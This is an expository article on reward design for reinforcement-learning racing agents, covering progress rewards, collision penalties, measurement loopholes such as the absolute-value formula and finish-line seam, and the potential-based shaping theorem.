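# Progress rewards and collision termination in autonomous racing, and how proxy rewards go wrong

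## Why racing agents are not trained on lap time alone

In autonomous racing, a computer program drives a vehicle round a circuit, in a simulator or on a real track, as fast as it can without crashing. Many of these programs learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that increases it. The formula for the reward largely determines what the program learns. Designers rarely use lap time alone, though it seems the obvious choice. Instead, they reward each bit of distance gained along the track, and when the vehicle crashes they apply a penalty, end the attempt, or do both. These rewards make learning feasible, but they don't fully match what the designers want, and the mismatch causes a good deal of odd driving.

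Much of the research uses a handful of test beds. F1TENTH, since renamed RoboRacer, is a model car at about one-tenth scale with a laser scanner and an on-board computer. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) surveys the work on it, which is done both in simulation and with physical cars. Gran Turismo is a series of PlayStation racing games with realistic car physics, where researchers can compare a program with thousands of human players. Research on ordinary road driving uses other simulators. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on learned driving, describes CARLA as a flexible 3D simulator that needs a lot of computation, and nuPlan and Waymax as simpler simulators built on driving data. Some of the evidence also comes from racing drones.

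### One car on one track

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent, the program that drives the car, to race alone against the clock. Ten times a second during training, the agent received an observation consisting of the car's velocity and acceleration, its angle to the track's centre line, 13 distance readings spread across the half-circle in front of the car, the previous steering command, a flag for wall contact, and the curvature of the road ahead. It then chose an action made of two numbers, a steering angle and a combined pedal value from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The policy, here a small neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Each action brought a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusted the network to increase the total reward.

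One attempt is an episode. In this case it lasted 100 seconds, or 1,000 decisions. An episode can stop by termination, meaning an event such as a crash after which the agent can earn nothing more, or at a time limit, a practical cut-off that is no part of the task. The total that the algorithm tries to raise is the return, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as a discounted sum. For an episode with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it is

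r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Every step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Fuchs and colleagues set γ to 0.98 for one of their cars, so at ten decisions a second a reward ten seconds away counted for about 13% of its face value.

### Lap time arrives too late and too rarely

The true objective is what the designers want. For a car alone on the track, that is the shortest lap without a crash. With opponents, it is to win within the rules, which is much harder to define precisely. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out that most people understand "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship" and would recognise it on sight, but that it is difficult to express as a quantity. The solo objective is easier to measure, so why not use lap time as the reward?

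Lap time is a sparse reward, meaning one that arrives rarely, because it is known only when a lap ends. In *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2021) trained simulated F1TENTH cars in episodes of at most 2,000 time steps, or 20 seconds at 100 steps a second. A car that chose a new command at every step would make 2,000 decisions in a full episode, and lap time would give it a single number for all of them. In practice, the group held each command for several steps. At four steps per command, the setting in one of their experiments, the car would still make 500 decisions.

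An untrained car steers more or less at random and hits a wall early on, so it has no lap time at all. The designer can give every unfinished lap the same score, such as zero, but then a car that crashes after three metres scores the same as one that crashes a metre short of the line, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring anything the second car did. The algorithm learns from differences in score between attempts, and there are none until a car completes a lap by luck.

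An agent may take a very long time to complete a lap by luck. Brunnbauer and colleagues gave five standard learning algorithms 8 million time steps each, about 22 hours of simulated driving. On the two harder of their three training tracks, none of the five learned to complete a lap, even though the agents were rewarded for distance gained. With a reward only at the finish line, they would have had almost nothing to learn from. The group had started by rewarding only finishing the race, then refined the reward step by step into one that gives continuous feedback.

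Suppose the agent does get past this stage, and one lap takes 20.0 seconds and the next takes 19.8. Some decisions in the second lap saved time, some lost it, and most probably made no difference, but the lap time reflects only their combined effect. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a later outcome is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as normal in decision problems outside the laboratory, which take a long time to complete and give late feedback with little sign of what caused it. Fuchs and colleagues give this as their reason for dropping lap time, which they call "a very sparse reward signal" whose changes are hard to attribute to specific actions.

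Discounting makes it even harder to learn from a reward given only at the finish line. The car that Fuchs and colleagues trained with γ = 0.98 took about 99 seconds to complete its lap, or some 994 decisions at the training rate. At the first decision, a reward given at the finish line would therefore count for only 0.98^994 of its value, or about two billionths. The designer could set γ to 1, but the discount was there to reduce noise in the learning signal.

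Whether lap time works as a reward depends on how many decisions each reward has to cover. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) studies agents that make one strategy decision per lap and do not steer the car. Each decision gets its own reward, a constant minus the lap time, with no discounting (γ = 1), so the highest return always corresponds to the shortest race. Even for strategy agents, rewarding only the final result can give too little feedback. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) reports that rewarding only the winner destabilises training, and adds a reward at each step.

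Frequent rewards are not enough on their own. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that sparsity is not what makes credit assignment hard. A simple case supports this. If a car receives one point at every time step of a fixed-length episode, whatever it does, the reward is as frequent as possible, but the agent learns nothing from it. The extra rewards have to depend on the driving in roughly the right way.

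### Progress and collisions as stand-ins

The usual replacement is the progress reward. At each time step the agent receives

r = p(now) − p(one step ago),

where p is the distance covered along the track. A beginner that wobbles forward for three metres now earns more than one that wobbles forward for two, and the difference shows up within a fraction of a second of the steering that caused it.

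*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) ties this reward to lap time with a neat argument. Human racers watch a dashboard display of their time gap to a reference lap and check whether a corner made it grow or shrink. Take the change in that gap as the reward, and let the reference lap run at a constant speed v along the centre line. In one time step of length Δt the car gains a distance Δs, which the reference car would have needed Δs/v to cover, so the real car has gained Δs/v − Δt on it. Since Δt and v are fixed, the only part that the driving can change is Δs, and that is progress. (Dropping the constant Δt is harmless only if all episodes last equally long. Otherwise it alters what an early end is worth.)

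Rewards of this kind are current practice for different types of vehicle. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) uses progress to avoid "sparse rewards like raw lap time". *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (2026) rewards a simulated motorcycle every fifth of a second for its displacement along the course, and *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats continuous feedback as established practice for drones. Road driving has a milder form of the same problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes the reward for completing the task as sparse and lists many additions to it, such as a bonus at each waypoint or a small reward for every time step without a collision.

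However, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones against each other without any progress reward. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it from behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. In simulated duels, the resulting policies beat rival policies, including ones trained on progress, in 91% of races on average. This suggests that an opponent can partly replace a progress reward. But when a drone trained alone, progress rewards led to competitive flying more reliably than gate rewards did, at least on tracks without obstacles. Each track also had five or six gates, so the gate rewards were still much more frequent than a reward for each lap would be.

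The second proxy is a collision rule. A progress reward contains no term for damage, so designers penalize crashes, end the episode when one occurs, or do both, as Brunnbauer and colleagues did.

Both turn the reward into a proxy reward, a measurable quantity on which the agent trains in place of the true objective. Without discounting, the progress rewards for a finished lap add up to one lap, whether the car took 18 seconds or 40. They reward speed only indirectly, through a time limit, which lets a faster car cover more ground before the cut-off, and through discounting, which makes ground covered early worth more than the same ground covered late. Fuchs and colleagues, who use the term "proxy reward", say that maximising progress comes close to minimising lap time if the discount factor is high enough. A lower discount factor makes credit assignment easier but makes the reward a poorer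 match for the goal. In their game, discounting weakened the incentive to brake, since braking reduces progress immediately and increases it only later in the corner.

A designer who adds a collision rule has to choose a penalty for crashing, and the true objective does not contain one. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) trained a real model car that made 20 decisions a second. Each step at the top speed of 10 metres a second earned 20 points, and a collision deducted 16. The penalty therefore cancelled the reward from about four hundredths of a second at top speed, which is less than one step. Most of the deterrence presumably came from the progress reward that a car could no longer earn after crashing. The group chose these weights by trial and error, and different weights would have encouraged a different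 level of risk-taking.

In races against opponents, the reward also has to account for blame in collisions. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that beat some of the world's best players of the game. Human stewards consider the context when they decide who caused a collision, but the agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. The team tried to model fault, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting driving much too aggressive. The team then penalised the agent for any collision it was involved in, regardless of blame, which is workable but differs from the sporting code.

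Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate behaviour so that an agent learns faster. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) warns that too much shaping can divert the agent from the original task, although one form, potential-based shaping, provably keeps the best policies the same. Goodhart's law describes the general hazard: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In reinforcement learning, the extreme result is reward hacking, where the agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. In the video game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circled through the same targets for points and never finished the race. A proxy can also do subtler damage without reward hacking. If the designer sets the crash penalty too high, a car may brake a little too early at every corner and lose time on every lap.

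## How progress along a track is measured and turned into reward

A simulator stores a car's position as coordinates, which designers can convert into distance along the track in several ways. Nearly all of these methods give the same distance on a straight road, but they differ in bends, at the finish line and when the car goes backwards. In those cases, the choice of method affects how much reward a car can get without racing well.

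### The progress map

Brunnbauer and colleagues use a lookup table. They start from an occupancy grid, an overhead image of the track in which each pixel is either free or blocked by a wall. They had existing layouts for most of their tracks. For Treitlstrasse, which they also built in a lecture hall in Vienna, they drove the car around the track by hand and computed the grid from the data it collected.

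Next they apply a distance transform, a standard image operation that gives each free pixel its distance from a chosen set of pixels, here the starting line. On a closed circuit, this distance must be measured along the road in one direction, because the straight-line distance from the start would rise for half a lap and then fall. Dividing by the lap length scales the distances to between 0 and 1. The resulting progress map has one value for each 5 cm cell.

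All of this happens before training. During training, the simulator supplies the car's pose (its position and heading), and the program reads the progress value p from the cell under the car. The reward at time step t is

r = c · |p(t) − p(t−1)|

where c is a constant. If the car hits a wall or another object, it receives a penalty and the episode ends. On the Austria track, which is 79.45 metres long, a car doing 3 metres a second covers 3 cm in each hundredth of a second, or about 0.0004 of a lap, so it earns about 0.0004c per step.

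The car steers using 1,080 laser distance readings spread over 270 degrees. Only the reward calculation uses the map and the car's true position, so the group could run the trained policy on a physical car without a map.

Brunnbauer's 2021 thesis on the same system, *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, describes the rewards that the group discarded. They tried giving a score for a finished lap and deducting a small constant at every step until the car reached the finish, but neither gave good results. They also divided the track into sections and scored the time for each. This failed too, and Brunnbauer suspects that the hundreds of time steps between sections were still too many. The group also tried rewarding speed and deducting points for abrupt steering and crashes.

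### What the cars learned with it

The group trained cars on three tracks and kept a fourth, Barcelona, for testing. The algorithm they favoured, Dreamer, is model-based, which means that it learns to predict the results of its actions and then trains on those predictions. They compared it with five standard model-free algorithms (D4PG, MPO, SAC and two versions of PPO), which learn directly from the driving. Dreamer had 2 million time steps, and each of the others had 8 million. At regular intervals the group placed the car at a fixed starting point and recorded the furthest progress it made in 40 seconds.

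| Track | Length | Narrowest point | Tightest bend (radius) | Best model-free result | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 61.20 m | 3.53 m | 7.68 m | about 2 laps | about 2 laps |
| Austria | 79.45 m | 1.86 m | 2.78 m | about 0.4 lap | a full lap |
| Treitlstrasse | 51.65 m | 0.89 m | 3.55 m | about 0.8 lap | about 0.8 lap or almost 2, depending on the version |
| Barcelona | 201.00 m | 1.86 m | 2.98 m | testing only | testing only |

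On Austria, every model-free agent got stuck at the second turn, a tight right-hander. The group started more episodes just before it to give the agents practice, but none of them got round reliably.

The two Dreamer results on Treitlstrasse come from two versions of the algorithm, one whose internal model learned to reconstruct the laser scan and one whose model learned to reconstruct a small map of the walls around the car. The map version managed almost two laps, while the scan version on average got no further than the best model-free agents. The scan version did better on unfamiliar tracks, and after training on Austria alone it could complete a lap of every other track. A Dreamer training run took about 48 hours, compared with 8 to 12 for the model-free algorithms.

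All the agents had the same reward, so the experiment compares algorithms and gives little evidence about whether another reward would have worked better. The ranking of the algorithms is also uncertain. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Moustafa and Dusparic, 2025) cites later work in which this use of Dreamer gave slower laps than model-free methods. *Residual Policy Learning Facilitates Efficient Model-Free Autonomous Racing* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more efficient model-free method for high-speed racing. In the original experiment, a hand-programmed controller that steers towards gaps in the laser scan had lap times similar to Dreamer's.

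The map version of Dreamer lapped faster than the scan version, but it often came dangerously close to the walls. On the physical car it crashed frequently, while the scan version completed a lap in about 28 seconds. The reward allowed close driving because it has no term for clearance. A car one centimetre from the wall earns as much as a car in the middle of the road until it makes contact. But both versions trained on that reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why only the map version drove like this. Brunnbauer suspects that the map version had overfitted to the simulated track, whose walls no longer quite matched the real ones after cars had hit them and people had reassembled them.

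### Driving backwards

The vertical bars in the reward formula denote an absolute value, so the formula as printed rewards a change in progress in either direction.

On the Austria track, one metre is 1/79.45, or about 0.0126, of a lap, so a car that drives one metre forward earns 0.0126c. If it then reverses to where it began, it earns another 0.0126c. It has collected about 0.025c without making any progress, and it can repeat this. With a signed difference, c · (p(t) − p(t−1)), the car would lose on the way back what it earned going forward, leaving a total of zero if discounting is ignored. The theorem on when added rewards leave the goal unchanged also relies on round trips earning nothing.

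The bars could be a misprint, since the expression in the paper is set equal to c · Δp, which most readers would take for a signed change. However, the thesis also has the bars, in a formula that differs in other ways. In the thesis, c is the number of time steps between the two readings, set to 1, and not a multiplier.

The documentation of the released software doesn't give the reward formula, which has to be read from the source code. For *racecar_gym*, the simulator that Brunnbauer built for these experiments, the documentation lists a task called "maximize_progress", with settings for the number of laps, the time limit and whether a collision ends the episode. The example given there has the collision setting switched off, so anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's rule has to switch it on. The guide to *Racing Dreamer*, the released training code, contains only commands for training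 and plotting. It seems that a car could have reversed, because a negative throttle command accelerates it backwards in the simulator.

Even under the formula as printed, shuttling wouldn't usually be the best way to earn reward. Reward per second is proportional to speed, and a car that reverses direction has to stop first, so its average speed is lower than that of a car that keeps going. Shuttling becomes attractive where the road ahead is dangerous, for instance just before a corner where the car nearly always crashes. There, the absolute value lets the car keep earning reward safely by staying away from the corner. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports that any agent did this. Brunnbauer writes that the model-free agents crashed or ran out of time at the hard corners, and attributes this to the shape of the track. The Dreamer agents did learn to get round the track.

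The absolute value would also have affected a result the group reported. The scan version of Dreamer completed a lap of the physical track in the opposite direction in about 31 seconds, and they count this as generalisation because the agent had not trained in that direction. But training episodes began with a random heading that was only biased towards the racing direction, so some may have begun with the car facing the wrong way. Under the printed formula, such a car would have earned full reward for continuing that way. If they ran that formula, the reversed lap was less new to the agent than it appears. If they used a signed difference instead, the result stands as they describe it.

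### Crossing the finish line

On a progress map, p drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the car crosses the start/finish line. If p is 0.999 at one reading and 0.001 at the next, the car has moved forward by 0.002 of a lap, about 16 cm on the Austria track, but subtracting the first reading from the second gives −0.998.

If the reward is the signed difference in position along the track, the car loses almost everything it has earned on the lap when it crosses the start line, so an agent that maximises reward would learn to stop short of the line. If the reward is the absolute difference, the car gains almost a whole lap's reward for the 16 cm it travels in crossing the line, and the same again if it backs over it. Those 32 cm of driving earn nearly two laps' reward, about 80 times what a metre forward and a metre back would earn elsewhere on the track. A car that drives two laps of Columbia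 in 40 seconds covers about one lap in a 20-second training episode, so it will probably reach the line wherever it starts.

The usual remedy is a lap counter. If the program measures total progress as completed laps plus p, a car finishing its fourth lap goes from 3.999 to 4.001 and gains 0.002. But a counter that goes up when the car crosses the line forward and doesn't go down when it crosses backward creates another loophole. A car that has just started, at 0.001, can back over the line to 0.999 and appear to gain most of a lap. If it then drives forward over the line, the counter goes up and the car is credited with a full lap without having left the starting area.

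racecar_gym divides the track into numbered stretches, or checkpoints, which according to the documentation are there "to make sure agents are racing in clockwise direction". If a program credits a lap only after the car has passed through all the stretches in order, wobbling across the finish line doesn't count as a lap. The simulator also provides a wrong-way flag, which a designer can use to withhold reward while the car is going backwards.

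A simpler fix works for the reward alone and needs no record of the race. No car covers half a lap in one time step, so any apparent jump of more than half a lap must come from crossing the seam. The program adds 1 to differences below −0.5 and subtracts 1 from differences above 0.5. The forward crossing then gives +0.002 and the backward crossing gives −0.002.

### Slow cars and 5 cm cells

At 100 steps a second, a car doing 1 metre a second moves 1 cm per step, but the progress value changes only when the car enters a new 5 cm cell. The car gets no reward for four steps, then the reward for all five on the fifth. A car doing 1.1 metres a second gets the same rewards slightly more often. The total over a lap is right, but the reward at any single step doesn't distinguish the faster car from the slower one. At 3 metres a second, roughly the pace of two laps of Columbia in 40 seconds, about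 three steps in five bring a reward.

Holding each command for several steps reduces this problem. Brunnbauer lists eight steps as the setting for Dreamer. If the program adds up the reward over those eight steps, a car at 3 metres a second moves 24 cm and gets credit for either 20 or 25 cm. At half a metre a second, it moves 4 cm and gets credit for 0 or 5 cm, so the reward is still noisy for a slow car, and untrained cars are often slow. A designer could remove the jumps in measured progress by interpolating between neighbouring cells.

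The coarse grid would make the absolute value easier to exploit, because a car rocking a few millimetres back and forth across the edge of a cell would earn 5 cm of progress with each crossing.

### Other ways to measure progress

The most common alternative to a map is centreline projection, which finds the point on the track's centre line nearest to the car and measures how far along the line that point is. Gran Turismo agents have trained on this measure. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* rewards the signed change in this distance, adding a bonus for a completed lap and penalties for leaving the track, damage or too little progress. The car first completed a lap after about 15 million steps and lapped consistently after about 230 million. Lapping roughly two seconds faster took a further 600 million steps. The idea predates its use in learning. Ilie, Cabral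 and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, point out that centreline progress with a wall penalty is the same objective that engineers use in model predictive contouring control, where a planner recomputes the best path at every step.

Projection favours the inside of a bend. Suppose that the centre line has a radius of R and the car drives at a distance d to the inside of it. For every metre driven, the projected point moves

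R / (R − d)

metres. With a radius of 10 metres and the car 2 metres to the inside, that is 10/8, so the car earns 25% more per metre than it would on the centre line. Two metres to the outside it earns 10/12, or 17% less. Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as useful, since it gives a higher reward for shorter paths, and at equal speed the shorter path is indeed quicker. But speed isn't equal. Racing drivers often enter a corner from the outside because a wider arc lets them carry more speed through it, and on the way in they would earn less per metre than a car hugging the inside. They get it back only at the exit. An agent has to give enough weight to rewards a few seconds away to find that line.

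A progress map may not have this property. If its distance transform measures the shortest route through the free cells, the progress values of two neighbouring cells can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the car can't gain more progress than the distance it drives.

ROAR's *Reward Function*, a documentation page from an autonomous racing project, describes projecting the vehicle onto the closest point of a closed path of waypoints and rewarding the forward distance since the last step. Projection can fail in a tight hairpin, where the nearest point on the centre line may belong to the other leg, so a car that drifts sideways appears to jump ahead. The program can avoid this jump by searching only near the previous point.

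Some designers measure progress by counting waypoints. In *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a learned policy chooses how far ahead a conventional steering routine should aim, and part of its reward is the number of waypoints passed since the last step. Like the 5 cm cells, this rounds a slow car's progress to zero on many steps. The reward also penalizes stalling, when the speed stays below 0.05 metres a second, and counts any laser reading under 0.2 metres as a collision. Unlike Brunnbauer's reward, it therefore penalizes a car for nearly touching a wall.

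Commercial games often don't provide the track's position. *Measure of Progress*, a page about a learning environment for the racing game Trackmania, gives the lack of a built-in measure of progress as the main reason for using a reference line. In *TMRL*, a software framework for the same game, Bouteiller and Geze (2021) take the reference line from one recorded lap. The software divides the lap into equally spaced points, and at each step the car earns the number of points it has passed since the previous step. The recorded lap needn't be fast and only has to follow the track, but careless driving in it still affects the reward. If the driver swerved on a straight, that stretch contains extra points and earns more reward than its length justifies.

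For an older version of the game, Bouteiller and Geze reward the car's raw speed, an approach they call naive. A car can drive fast without getting far along the track, and the quickest way around it includes slowing down for sharp turns.

Speed along the track axis is a more careful version. Moustafa and Dusparic give their agents, at each step,

r = (v / v_max) · cos φ − d

where v is the car's speed, v_max its top speed, φ the angle between the car and the road, and d the distance from the centre line. The cosine removes credit for sideways motion: a car pointing 30 degrees off the road's direction keeps 87% of it. On a straight, this first term is proportional to the progress made per second. In a bend it isn't, because the car earns for metres driven and not for metres of track covered, so the outside lane earns as much per second as the inside lane and more in total. The second term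 then charges for any departure from the centre. If d is in metres, driving half a metre off the centre line costs as much as giving up half of top speed. That's a strong incentive to keep to the middle, and a racing line uses the full width of the road. Imamura and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier reward based on distance from the centre, which they say did not consider planning the shortest path. Moustafa and Dusparic also add or subtract one point for a completed lap, a crash and each change of position with an opponent.

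Another approach is to reward each piece of road only once. Gymnasium's *Car Racing* is a simple top-down game that generates a random track for each episode. On a track of N tiles, the car earns 1000/N points for its first visit to each tile and loses 0.1 for every frame, so a lap finished in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. A car that goes far off the track loses 100 points and the episode ends. Driving back and forth over the same tiles lowers the score, because repeat visits earn nothing and the car still loses 0.1 per frame. However, speed has little effect on the score. Cutting the lap from 732 frames to 632, a large improvement, adds only 10 points, or about 1%.

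Under the tile rule, missing one tile can also lower the score by much more than the tile is worth. A setting in the game is supposed to accept a lap once the car has visited 95% of the tiles, but according to Gymnasium's documentation, the check doesn't currently trigger because the car has already visited the start tile when the episode begins. The lap therefore ends only when the car has visited every tile. If the car clips a corner on a 300-tile track and misses one tile, it loses 3.3 points for that tile. But if it doesn't go back, the episode also runs to the limit of 1,000 frames. The final score is then 896.7 instead of 926.8, which puts it just below the threshold of 900 listed for the task.

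A drone racing course is a sequence of gates, and a designer can reward the drone for passing them, as Pasumarti and colleagues did. The drone gets no reward between gates and can take any route, which avoids the bias of a centre line. However, the rewards are far apart, as they were with the track sections that Brunnbauer tried and abandoned.

A denser reward for drones is the reduction in distance to the next gate since the last step. It needs neither a map nor a centre line, and it is signed, so flying away from the gate loses as much reward as flying back gains. It favours heading straight for the gate, even where a wider approach would position the drone better for the one after. When the drone passes through a gate, the target switches to the next one and the distance jumps from almost nothing to perhaps ten metres. The program has to measure both distances in each subtraction to the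 same gate, or it will record that jump as ten metres of lost progress.

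## When a progress reward leaves the goal unchanged

With a signed progress reward, a car that drives a metre forward and a metre back earns a net reward of zero. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general theorem about rewards that cancel in this way. It gives conditions under which a designer can add rewards for intermediate behaviour without changing which policies are best. Most progress rewards in racing don't meet these conditions, although they appear to.

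### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. Such a process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R, and a discount factor γ. For a racing car, the state includes position, heading and velocity. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Whenever the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of R, the extra reward

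F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

According to the theorem, the policies that are optimal for R + F are the same ones that are optimal for R.

To see why, follow one attempt through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second takes γΦ(s₁) away again. The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. A sum that collapses like this is a telescoping sum, and after T steps only two terms remain:

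γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. No policy can influence that state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

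Because the whole ranking of policies is unchanged, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy. The cancellation also happens within each attempt, regardless of what the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) use this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* to extend the guarantee to agents with a limited view, such as a car that steers by a laser scan.

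By the second half of the theorem, a potential difference is the only kind of added reward that is always safe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* claims that any other change may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Any other added reward would therefore spoil some task, but it may be harmless in the task at hand. Suppose that the fastest lap of a certain track never touches a wall. A penalty for touching the wall isn't a potential difference, but it lowers only the scores of other policies, so the best policy stays the best. On a track where a car can save time by leaning on the barrier, the same penalty changes which policy is best.

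Knowing which moves are impossible, for instance that cars can't teleport, is not enough to give a designer more freedom in choosing the reward. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential differences are still the only safe choice, as long as different actions could lead to the different possible next states.

### Round trips

Without discounting, F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and these differences sum to zero around any closed loop. A car that moves from 0.10 of a lap to 0.12, then to 0.15, then back to 0.10 earns 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0. This rules out the kind of reward that led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles in a 1998 experiment.

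With discounting, an agent that takes a loop of L steps starting and ending in s₀ earns a shaping reward of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀) for the loop. This is close to zero but not exactly zero, and it is slightly positive if Φ(s₀) is negative. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. The agent still can't raise its total shaping reward by looping, because that total is −Φ(s₀) with or without the loop.

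Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested what happens without this balance. Their agent could see only nearby squares on a small grid and had to find the single opening in a wall or a line of lava. One version of the reward gave it a bonus for each step closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away. Reaching the goal was worth at most 1 point, but an agent that moved back and forth until time ran out collected 11 or more in bonuses. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs. When the reward used the same distances in potential-based form, agents in the wall version reached the goal in 97% of final tests. The absolute value in the formula that Brunnbauer and colleagues printed would be worse still, because it rewards movement in both directions.

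### Progress without discounting

If the potential p is the car's position, measured as completed laps plus the fraction of the current one, and γ = 1, then F is the signed progress reward. Its sum over an episode telescopes to the final position minus the starting position. Using progress as the only reward therefore amounts to adding shaping to a true reward of zero. It ranks policies by where the car is when the episode ends, so a slow lap earns as much as a fast one.

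Driving faster increases the return only if there is a time limit, discounting or a penalty per step. Maximising the distance covered before a time limit is close to minimising lap time, but the two can differ at the end. An agent that could observe the clock would take the last corner too fast, because the slow exit would come after the episode ended. With a penalty of c per step, a lap finished in T steps has a return of 1 − cT, which is highest for the fastest lap.

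### What a discounted agent maximises

The discounted case takes one line of algebra. Split the progress made in a single step as follows, where pₜ is the position at step t:

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = (γpₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (1−γ)pₜ₊₁.

The first bracket is a potential difference in the theorem's form, so over an endless run its discounted sum is −p₀. What remains is the second part, and the discounted progress reward adds up to

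−p₀ + (1−γ) Σ γᵗ pₜ₊₁, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on sum to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of its future positions, with the nearest positions weighted most. If a crash ends the episode, the formula still holds if we treat the car as staying at the crash site forever.

The potential difference can't affect which policy is best, so the whole incentive to drive fast comes from the other part, which rewards the car at every step in proportion to how far along the track it is. If a designer used the theorem's formula, γp(s′) − p(s), as the entire reward, every policy would have the same return over an endless run, and the car would have no incentive to move.

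The weighted average is also the car's expected position at the end of a race that has a chance of 1−γ of stopping after every step. With γ = 0.99, the race lasts 100 steps on average, or 10 seconds at ten decisions a second. With the values that Fuchs and colleagues chose for their two cars, 0.98 and 0.982, it lasts an average of 5 and about 5.6 seconds, a small fraction of a lap. The decision rate matters as much as γ does. At 100 decisions a second, a race with γ = 0.99 lasts only one second on average.

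Lap time depends only on when the car crosses the line. If one car is ahead of another at every moment, it does better on both lap time and discounted progress. The two measures can rank the cars differently only if the car that is ahead at first falls behind later, as happens when a driver brakes too late.

### An example with late braking

Suppose a car approaches a corner that leads onto a long straight. If it brakes late, after one second it is 3 metres ahead of where early braking would have put it. But it leaves the corner more slowly and loses 5 metres on the straight. For simplicity, assume the whole 5-metre loss occurs ten seconds after the braking decision. Overall, late braking loses 2 metres, or 0.04 seconds at 50 metres a second, so braking early gives a faster lap.

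At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward one second away counts for 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. To the agent, late braking is worth 3 × 0.90 − 5 × 0.37, which is about +0.9 metres, so it brakes late. The result for other discount factors is:

| γ | Weight after 1 second | Weight after 10 seconds | Discounted value of braking late |
|---|---|---|---|
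| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 | +1.8 m |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | +0.9 m |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 | −0.2 m |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −1.6 m |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 m |

The preference flips at about γ = 0.994, but it also depends on when the car loses the 5 metres. If it loses them after three seconds instead of ten, they count as 3.7 metres at γ = 0.99, and the agent correctly brakes early. So a moderate discount factor can work for a corner that is soon followed by another, yet make the agent brake too late for a corner before a long straight.

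### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The proof assumed that the episode never ends. When a racing episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum. Its value depends on the last state, which depends on the driving, so it can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so for any γ above about 0.1 it prefers the ending with no true reward. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the attempt stops fixes this. Paying no shaping reward on the last step, which Grześ had once proposed, does not, because the states just before the two endings can have potentials that differ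 by just as much.

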